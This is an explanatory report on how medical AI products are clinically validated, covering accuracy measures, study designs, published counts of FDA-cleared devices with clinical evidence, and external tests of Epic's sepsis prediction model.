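# Clinical validation of health AI products: why it is often missing and what it requires

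## What does it mean to validate a medical AI product clinically?

Clinical validation means showing that a medical AI product gives accurate output for the patients, condition and setting its maker intends. Showing that the software runs properly and showing that using it improves patients' health are separate tasks. Companies and regulators use the word "validated" for all three, so a buyer who sees it in a brochure learns little without knowing what the seller tested.

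A sepsis alert is one example of a medical AI product. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from entries in their electronic record, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the risk passes a set level. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such product, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and Bayesian Health sells.

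The seller of a sepsis alert might claim that it runs correctly, that it predicts sepsis and that it saves lives. An engineer can check the first claim by entering records with known contents and confirming that the software produces the right score every time. Checking the second requires comparing the alerts with the eventual diagnoses of real patients, some with sepsis and some without. Medical Device Network reports a sensitivity of 82% for the sepsis alert TREWS, meaning that it flagged 82 of every 100 sepsis cases. Sensitivity doesn't measure how many patients without sepsis the software also flagged.

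A claim that a product saves lives needs a comparison of deaths with and without it. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five US hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. But clinicians do not respond to alerts at random. A doctor may respond faster on a quiet ward, or to a patient whose sepsis is obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway. Statisticians can adjust only for differences that were recorded. The result is encouraging, but a hospital should not expect deaths to fall by 18% just from switching the product on.

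Bayesian Health (2026) announced the clearance as "regulatory validation". The clearance was a 510(k), which is based on a device being substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Substantial equivalence is different from any of the three claims.

### The regulators' three-part scheme

The terms usually used to separate such claims come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. In *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), IMDRF divides the clinical evaluation of medical software into three parts and expects every product to pass all of them.

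Valid clinical association means that what the software reports has a well-founded link to the condition. For a sepsis alert, the maker needs evidence that the chosen vital signs and blood results change as sepsis develops. Makers can often find such evidence in published research or professional guidelines. If the link is new, the maker has to produce the evidence. IMDRF's example of a new link is software that combines mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to detect early illness.

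Analytical validation shows that the software reliably turns its input into the correct output. It also covers precision, which means the same input must give the same result on repeated runs. Makers generally do this work themselves during development, using curated databases or patient data they already hold.

Clinical validation concerns how a product performs in its target patients and for its intended use. The maker may run a new study, cite existing studies of the same use, or draw on studies of a different use if it can justify the extrapolation. If the maker cannot produce the evidence, IMDRF says it can change the intended use to one that the available evidence supports. For example, a product that began as a detector of sepsis in all adults may reach the market as an aid for a much narrower group. This is reasonable, but it means buyers should read the intended-use statement before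 the accuracy figures.

The scheme is ambiguous about whether a maker must prove that its product improves health. IMDRF defines "clinically meaningful" by a positive impact on the health of a person or population, which seems to require such proof. But the same definition admits outcomes related to the software's function, such as diagnosis or prediction of risk, and most of the measures IMDRF gives as examples are accuracy figures. On a natural reading, a maker can complete the third part by showing good accuracy in the right patients, without measuring whether their health improves. It is clearer to use "clinical validation" for showing that accuracy, and to treat better health, or clinical benefit, as something the maker still has to show.

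How much independent review the evidence needs depends on the software's risk. IMDRF sorts software into four categories by the seriousness of the condition and how directly the output determines care. A sepsis alert, which picks out early signs of a condition that can kill, seems to belong in the second-highest category, where IMDRF considers independent review more important. The reviewer may still be an employee of the company, provided that person has no conflict of interest and took no significant part in development. For some low-risk software, the maker may declare its own evidence adequate if local law allows.

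None of this is law. The FDA issued the text as its own guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it in January 2026, as McCarty's *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026) and the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) report. European Commission guidance on evidence for medical software still takes the scheme's concepts into account, and IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, still cites its definitions. The draft also distinguishes external validation from clinical evaluation. In external validation, researchers test only the model, keeping it fixed and using patients from places or periods that its developers did not use to build it. Clinical evaluation has to cover the whole device, including the person who uses it and the workflow around them.

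### What the accuracy figures measure

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate the standard performance measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The external validation included 894 women, 434 with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one. Women with an estimated risk at or above a threshold of 10% were classed as high risk. At this threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and correctly classed the other 296 as low risk.

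Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both are calculated among people whose true diagnosis is known, but a doctor using the test has only the flag and wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged people who have the condition. For ADNEX, it is 414 of 578, or 72%.

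All of these change if someone moves the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, or just AUC) does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1; ADNEX scored 0.91.

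A model can rank people well and still get every risk wrong. Calibration is how closely estimated risks match what happens. Among people to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. ADNEX underestimated risk in this group, which had 23% more malignant tumours than its estimates implied. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to be at low risk. A seller who quotes only an AUROC therefore leaves out the information about calibration that a doctor needs.

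A test's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common the condition is, so a figure measured in one population can be misleading in another. Suppose a hospital uses a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people, of whom 2% are ill. The test catches 180 of the 200 ill people and raises false alarms for 980 of the 9,800 well people. Of its 1,160 alarms, 180 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 15.5%. If the developer had measured the same test on 10,000 records, half of them from ill people, the positive predictive value would have been 90%.

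| | 2% ill | Half ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 | 5,000 |
| True alarms | 180 | 4,500 |
| False alarms | 980 | 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 90% |

The test is the same across the columns. Developers often have good reason to build a test set in which half the patients are ill, since sick patients are scarce and a balanced set measures sensitivity efficiently. But the 90% predictive value from such a set does not apply to a hospital's wards at 2% prevalence, where staff would see more than five false alarms for every true one. Raising the predictive value there to even 50%, with the same sensitivity, would require a specificity of about 98%.

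Plain accuracy, the share of all people whom the test classifies correctly, misleads in the other direction. The test in the example classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly. Labelling everyone "not ill" would be correct for 9,800 of them, but would miss every person who is ill.

### Why accuracy does not settle benefit

Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination (the ranking ability that AUROC measures) and good calibration are not enough to conclude that doctors can use a model for decisions. False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. For ADNEX, the 10% threshold implies that a surgeon would accept up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each one that a malignant tumour requires. Compared with giving every woman the advanced operation, using the model would spare about 33 women in 100 an unneeded one but miss about 2 cancers per 100 women. If each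 missed cancer weighs as much as nine unneeded operations, the model's net benefit is equivalent to sparing roughly 13 unneeded operations per 100 women.

This kind of calculation is called net benefit. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the paper, lists it among the essential things to report, along with AUROC and a calibration plot. Net benefit is a better guide than accuracy alone, but it is still a projection from records, and it assumes that surgeons would do what the model suggests.

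Whether a medical AI product helps patients depends partly on how clinicians respond to it. A sepsis alert helps only if it arrives before the staff have noticed the problem themselves, if someone reads and believes it, and if the benefit of the treatment that follows outweighs the harm from unnecessary antibiotics. The IMDRF draft lists over-reliance on the software, dismissal of it, and alert fatigue among the ways this can go wrong, and warns that such problems may develop over time and escape early testing. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026), an opinion paper by a cardiologist, cites a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An accuracy study of the software alone covers only one of these three cases. The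 paper recommends testing all three for medical tools and, where relevant, measuring the effect on outcomes as well.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that prediction models with strong discrimination or calibration after deployment can still worsen patient outcomes, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model might predict poor survival for a certain group of patients after a demanding treatment, leading doctors to withhold it. If the patients then die, the model looks highly accurate, even though some of them might have lived with treatment. Measuring accuracy can't detect this harm, because the deaths that match the prediction resulted from doctors acting on it. The researchers propose evaluating such models by their effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

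### Study designs and endpoints

A retrospective study uses existing records. For a sepsis alert, researchers might run the software over last year's admissions and count what it would have flagged. This is cheap and quick, and it can measure accuracy well if the records are sound, but it cannot show how clinicians would have responded, because none of them saw an alert. Researchers plan a prospective study before they collect the data. In one form, the silent run (IMDRF calls it "silent mode"), the product processes live patient data but clinicians cannot see its output. This tests whether the software works when records arrive incomplete and late, without affecting care. In other prospective studies, clinicians see the output, and researchers can observe what they do with it.

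If patients do better after a hospital starts using a product, the cause may be something else, such as a new sepsis protocol or a milder winter. A randomised trial is the most direct way to test whether the product improves health, because it assigns patients, clinicians or wards by chance to use the product or not, so that the groups differ, on average, only in that respect.

The design of a study and what it measures are separate choices, and marketing material tends to blur them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, usefully classify endpoints (the results a study sets out to measure). Patient-centred outcomes include death, stroke, disability, quality of life and the burden of symptoms. Process measures describe how care runs, such as workflow efficiency, or length of stay with no direct link to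 a clinical event. Surrogate endpoints stand in for outcomes that patients would feel. They include sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, along with physiological measurements that nobody has tied to a clinical outcome. By this standard, a randomised trial that reports only faster antibiotics has measured a process. It may well be a good trial, and faster antibiotics may well save lives, but other evidence is needed to show that they do.

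Not every product needs a trial with death as its endpoint. The IMDRF draft accepts designs ranging from sound retrospective studies to prospective studies in the setting where the product is used, depending on the product's purpose and risk. In the draft's example of software that marks possible cancers on an image, an evaluation may concentrate on whether the marks are accurate and clinically useful. An evaluation of an automated insulin system, by contrast, should focus on whether the device as a whole controls the patient's condition.

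### The main kinds of product and their errors

How accurate a product must be depends on how much harm an error can do. The same draft lists the considerations: how serious the condition is, whether a later step in care would catch the mistake, and whether the output triggers action automatically. These vary considerably across the products that hospitals and patients now use.

Image-reading software marks, measures or prioritises findings in scans, X-rays and slides. A missed tumour can delay treatment, particularly if the radiologist has come to look less carefully at areas the software hasn't marked. A false mark leads to further scans or a biopsy the patient did not need. Models that write descriptions of images can also describe images they were never given. Fraser cites a study in which models did this for individual clinical images at rates from 0 to 100%.

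When a risk alert system misses a case, staff are roughly where they would have been without it, unless they have started to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine. False alarms take up staff time and lead to needless tests and drugs, and when there are enough of them, staff start to dismiss the true alarms too. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the sepsis model made by Epic, the records company, as an example of both missed cases and false alarms.

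Note-writing tools draft the record of a consultation from its audio. Typical errors are an invented symptom, a missing allergy or a wrong dose. The harm often comes weeks later, when another clinician reads the note and has no reason to doubt it.

Some decision support software suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment to a clinician. A wrong suggestion does harm only if the clinician follows it, so the clinician is the safeguard. Clinicians are least likely to catch a bad suggestion when they most want the tool's help, such as when they are tired or working outside their specialty. A fluent explanation also makes a bad suggestion harder to spot.

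Often no professional reviews what a chatbot tells a patient. Someone with chest pain who gets false reassurance may stay at home while having a heart attack, and no professional will know about the conversation. An over-cautious answer sends a healthy person to an emergency department, which burdens them and makes other patients wait longer.

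## How much clinical evidence do the products on the market have?

A little over half of the AI devices on the US market have a clinical study on public record. About one in a hundred has a randomised trial, and researchers have found only a few trials designed to measure deaths, strokes or other outcomes that patients would notice. Published estimates of the share of products with evidence range from 0.2% to 81%, mostly because researchers looked in different places and accepted different kinds of evidence.

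### The count of 1,357 US devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues made the largest of these counts. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public trial register, for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of those 34, 12 had results on the register and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. Only 3 devices (0.2% of the 1,357) had a trial whose primary endpoint was a patient-centred outcome.

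| Specialty | Share with a linked trial | Devices with a linked trial |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |
| Other | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |

Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices and lowers the overall share with a linked trial. Outside radiology, 31 of 298 devices (about one in ten) had one. The researchers advise caution in interpreting differences between the smaller specialties because they are based on very few trials.

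Most of the 34 trials were small. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, 16 enrolled between 100 and 500, and nine enrolled more than 500. Companies sponsored 32 of them. Company sponsorship isn't improper, since trials cost money and the maker has the most to gain from one, but a sponsor usually has a large say in choosing the endpoint. In 28 trials, the primary endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate.

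Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients. Five reported them by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Nearly all the trials excluded children, and 5 of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. A hospital that wants to use a heart-monitoring device on its maternity ward may therefore find no trial data for patients like its own.

### Trials that the search could miss

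Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly by extracting their registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices. They also ran an automated search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device names alongside outcome terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". A summary page covers the evidence behind a clearance, so it is unlikely to include a trial that began later or that a university ran without the company. This seems to be why the researchers list no trial confined to a single country outside the US, even though they cite MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography screening.

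The radiology figure also looks too low compared with another count. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the FDA summaries of 717 radiology devices and found prospective testing for 33 of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues started from a longer list and linked only three devices to a trial. Both figures can be right, because a company can run a prospective study and describe it to the FDA without putting it on a public register. The 0.3% therefore reflects how often companies register studies as much as how often they run them.

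Abulibdeh's 0.9% figure for papers is far below the share of devices with any published research, because the 12 papers counted all belong to devices that already had a linked trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) searched two literature databases for the names of 691 devices and their makers. It found peer-reviewed research on the performance of 272 devices, or 39%, which is about forty times Abulibdeh's figure.

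The true number of devices with patient-outcome trials is probably also higher than three. But such devices are unlikely to make up a large share of the market, because searches that didn't depend on register links also found very little evidence on patient outcomes. Lin and colleagues found patient outcomes in the FDA summaries of only 3 of the 691 devices they reviewed. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) covers 16 products sold in Europe for analysing lung nodules, the small spots on a scan that may be early cancers. It found 60 peer-reviewed studies of these products, and none measured patient outcomes.

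In other ways, the count overstates the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, but they classify four as retrospective in their table. They may have meant that the sponsors registered the trials in advance. Dropping the four would leave 30 devices, or 2.2%. The researchers also did not score the trials for risk of bias, so weak trials count as much as sound ones.

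A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. Most ordinary devices also reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, and many of them may have no better evidence, so the count can't show that AI makers are worse than other device makers. This hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI product, because a product without evidence is no safer when other devices lack evidence too.

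### What the FDA's public records contain

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) used a much less demanding criterion. They checked the FDA's public documents on 903 devices authorised by August 2024 for a clinical performance study of any kind, and found one for 505 devices (56%). For 218 (24%), the documents explicitly stated that no such study had been done, and for the other 180 (20%), they left this unclear.

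Even for the 505, the public record often omits basic details about the study. For 259 devices, it does not give the study's design. Of the remaining studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. Sensitivity figures were available for 183 devices, so for most of the 505 a doctor cannot learn from the public documents what share of sick patients the device caught. An AUROC was available for 82. Fewer than a third of the devices had any data by sex, and fewer than a quarter had any by age.

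An earlier count drew more attention. In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine that 226 (43%) of the 521 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2022 lacked clinical validation data. MedTech Dive described this as more than 40% of the devices having no clinical evidence. Windecker's data give a similar share, 44%, if devices with no study are combined with those whose documents left the question open. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two teams covered different periods, but it suggests that a good part of the 43% could be devices whose documents don't say whether they were tested, rather than devices whose documents say they weren't.

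Public documents often mention no clinical study because companies decide much of what goes into them. On the web page for its device list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA warns that the summaries leave out most of the information a company may submit. A company may therefore have a study it hasn't made public, and a buyer can ask to see it. The lack of a reported study is still a reasonable warning sign, because in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found more frequent recalls among devices without one.

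Where companies do describe their studies, the samples are often small. Lin and colleagues found a sample size for 323 of their 691 devices, with a median of 300 and a range from 5 to 374,160. If 60 of the 300 people in a study have the condition and the device flags 54 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from about 80% to 95%. If 20 of those 60 people are over 75 and the device flags 18 of them, the interval for that age group runs from about 70% to 97%. A study of this size can show that a device works to some degree, but not that it works equally well in older patients.

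Companies reported the demographic make-up of the study population in only 31 of the 691 summaries, and the number of study sites in only 127.

### Why the percentages disagree

The percentage of devices with a prospective study can vary several-fold depending on the denominator. Windecker and colleagues found 53 such devices, counting randomised studies as prospective. That is 6% of all 903 devices, 10% of the 505 with any study, and 22% of the 246 whose study design is known. All three percentages are correct, but a company and its critics would probably cite different ones.

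The same problem occurs in Lin and colleagues' summary, which reports randomised trials for six devices, or "1.6%". That percentage is based on the 368 devices with a stated study design. Six is 0.9% of all 691 devices.

Definitions of a clinical study vary at least as much. Of Windecker's 903 devices, 211 were outside radiology. Even if all 211 had a clinical study, so did at least 294 of the 692 radiology devices, or 42%. Sivakumar and colleagues worked from FDA summaries of a very similar set of radiology devices and found "clinical testing" for only 29%. The two lists differ far too little to explain this gap, so the teams must have meant different things by a clinical study. Sivakumar and colleagues also found that a person had operated the device during testing for 56 devices, or 8%, although in practice a radiologist works alongside most of them.

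Studies also define "patient outcomes" differently. Lin and colleagues accepted vital signs as a patient outcome, while Abulibdeh and colleagues would usually class them as a surrogate. Both teams counted three devices, but there is no particular reason to think they were the same three.

A round number can also make a vague definition harder to notice. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,016 devices and reported prospective validation for fewer than 20%. That is compatible with Windecker's 6%, although it sounds higher.

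European law requires makers to provide clinical evidence, but this evidence is not public, so researchers have to count journal papers instead. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for papers on 173 radiology products that were on the European market in March 2023. They found at least one for 66% of the products, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. For 31% of the products, some of the research went beyond accuracy, including studies of cost and of whether radiologists read scans better with the software. Of the papers added since 2020, 45% came from researchers independent of the seller and 16% were prospective.

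Antonissen's team also followed 85 products that appeared in both years. The share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, so products do gather evidence as they age, but less is available when they are first used on patients. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Among products for reading tissue slides that had any publications, about half had them only after regulatory approval.

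Eye care has an unusually high share of products with published research. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 36 devices that analyse images of the eye, and 29 of them had at least one peer-reviewed study. But eight of those 29 had only one study, and 38% of all the studies were independent of the manufacturer.

| Count | Products | What qualified as evidence | Share of products |
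|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 US devices | Linked trial with a patient-centred primary endpoint | 0.2% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 US devices | Randomised study in FDA documents | 1.3% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 US devices | Any linked trial | 2.5% |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 US radiology devices | Prospective testing in FDA documents | 5% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US devices | Peer-reviewed paper | 39% |
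| *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* | 26 pathology products | Peer-reviewed external validation | 42% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 US devices | Any clinical study in FDA documents | 56% |
| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 European radiology products | Peer-reviewed paper | 66% |
| *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* | 36 eye-imaging devices | Peer-reviewed paper | 81% |

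Other reviews count studies rather than products. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026) reports randomised evaluation in 16 (5.8%) of its core records. This is not the share of products that have a randomised trial, because a product that nobody has written about can't appear in such a review, while a popular one may appear many times.

### Counts of startups

Device counts provide little information about companies, since one large manufacturer may hold dozens of clearances. The best-known count by company is *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (Day, Shah and colleagues, 2022), which examined 224 US companies that sold digital products for preventing, diagnosing or treating disease and had raised at least $2 million in a venture round. The sample covers digital health in general, so not every company in it sells AI.

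Each company scored one point for every trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and one for every FDA filing. The median score was 1; 98 companies (44%) scored 0, and 45 (20%) scored 5 or more. The score was almost unrelated to how much money a company had raised or how many clinical claims it made on its website. Thirty-two companies with a score of 0 made at least one clinical claim.

The score can overstate or understate a company's evidence. An FDA filing earns a point even if the company did no clinical study, and Windecker's count shows that many clearances involved none. A trial earns a point even if it shows that the product doesn't work. But a company with several good journal papers and no registered trial gets no credit for them. Rock Health, the venture fund and advisory firm that supplied the data and employed three of the researchers, defends leaving papers out on the grounds that they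 often test a general method, such as cognitive behavioural therapy by video, without testing the company's own version of it. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to read the papers rather than ignore them all. Rock Health also invests in digital health companies, although nobody who handles its investments took part in the study.

Staff at Included Health, a company that offers virtual care and helps patients find services, objected in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness* (Marshall, Yurkovic et al., 2023) that adding up trials and FDA filings is unfair to companies whose services the FDA doesn't review. They would also give credit for accreditation and externally validated methods, among other things. They are right about the filings, but the objection is weaker for trials, because a company can register a trial whether or not the FDA reviews its product. Accreditation may show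 that a service is well run, but it is poor evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

Day and colleagues collected their data in 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated the study in the same form. The closest figure is undated and comes from *The Growing Importance of Clinical Strength in Digital Health Ventures*, which the commercial data firm Galen Growth published in 2022 or later. It reports that 24% of private digital health ventures, both worldwide and in North America, have a trial, a regulatory filing or a peer-reviewed paper. Day and colleagues found a higher share, 56%, even without counting papers, but they included only companies with products for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Galen Growth counts all digital health ventures, including those with no reason to run a clinical trial, such as companies that sell appointment software. The two figures therefore can't show whether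 startups' clinical evidence has become better or worse.

More recent data from Galen Growth covers studies instead of companies. Digital health ventures started 720 clinical trials in 2021 and 477 in 2025, a fall of about a third. Over the same period, their yearly output of peer-reviewed papers rose from 12,284 to 22,863. The firm thinks companies are publishing more retrospective analyses and secondary papers, which use evidence they already hold and cost less than new trials. That seems plausible, though the number of active companies may also have changed. Either way, the increase in papers doesn't show that companies are testing more products on patients.

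### Products that no device count covers

All the US device counts start from the FDA's list of AI devices, which had about 1,450 entries by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA says the list isn't comprehensive. The agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, so it can miss devices whose summaries use other words.

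The law creates a much larger gap in the list. The FDA can review only software that counts as a medical device, and Congress has excluded several kinds, including software for administrative support, electronic patient records and general wellness, and some decision support software whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. Tools that draft consultation notes are therefore usually missing from the list, as is much of the software that advises doctors. Chatbots for the general public are mostly absent too. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots and note-writing tools.

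These products may well reach more patients than the listed devices do. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that 72% of physicians are using AI in their practice this year, much of it through consumer tools that are not validated medical devices. Researchers have tested some of these tools individually, but the share with clinical evidence is unknown because no regulator keeps a list of them.

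## How should accuracy be tested, and why do good scores fall in new hospitals?

Researchers should test a fixed version of a product on consecutive patients at hospitals that had no part in building it, and compare its output with diagnoses that doctors reached independently. Scores often fall in such tests, sometimes because the product is less accurate when the patients or the records are different. In other cases the product was never as accurate as its score suggested, because the original test counted predictions as correct even when they came too late to be useful. The sepsis model sold by the records company Epic had both problems.

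### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version adds up weighted entries from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic built it from the pooled records of three health care organisations and advised hospitals to set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

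Researchers at Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 33%, compared with the roughly 18% that would have been caught by alerting on the same number of stays at random.

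Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts (12%) were correct, and in most of those cases the patient received antibiotics promptly anyway. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's figure and his team's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, so the model learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, but did not say that Epic had made an error in its analysis.

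Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found a further problem in a larger set of Michigan records, covering 77,582 stays (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria, and order antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. If the model's score rises after the order but before the criteria are met, an ordinary accuracy study still counts it as an early prediction, though it gives the doctor no new information. The researchers therefore calculated the model's accuracy three times, excluding more of the late scores each time.

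| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than random ranking. Part of the drop may be because staff had placed fewer orders of any kind by that point, which left the model with less data. But an early warning has to work with whatever is in the record before anyone suspects sepsis, so the lowest figure is the most relevant to what hospitals were buying.

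Epic disputed the significance of the finding. A spokesperson told Becker's, for *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence of better patient outcomes. An accuracy study can't confirm or refute that claim about benefit. Other validations do support the Michigan result on accuracy. TechTarget describes a review by researchers at Northwell Health of 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. But the results vary widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites figures from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version.

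### Tests of the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and health systems can train it on their own past records before switching it on. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

The largest test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each adopted the new version. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

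| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The second version is a real improvement. When the researchers ran the first version silently on the same patients, it did worse at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and predictive values from 7% to 14%. The second version also kept much more of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

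The evidence on that last point isn't entirely consistent. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Using the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model, they saw no drop when they excluded scores generated after the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic. When they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate result doesn't fit comfortably with that conclusion, though it is hard to interpret because another measure, which summarises predictive value across thresholds, rose at the same time.

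Most alerts from the second version are still false. In Wong's study, no more than about a quarter of flagged patients had sepsis at any of the four sites, and Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which the predictive value exceeded 50%.

### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Scores probably fall most often because the new hospital's patients are different. A model can easily distinguish a patient with sepsis from one with a sprained ankle, but it has more trouble when everyone is seriously ill. In the Mass General Brigham study, in 68% of visits the emergency department treated the patient and sent them home, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. The same model in the same hospitals had an AUROC of 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The 0.89 is therefore of little use to a hospital that wants alerts only for its inpatients.

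The same effect probably explains much of the variation between Wong's four sites. The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres with complex patients and more sepsis that began after admission. In an earlier study of the first version, accuracy was also lower in hospitals that had more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

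Sometimes the developer has no data on a group that the hospital treats. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that trials of AI devices, particularly in neurology, frequently left out people who don't speak English and people with mental impairment. The devices may be just as accurate for these groups, but nobody has checked.

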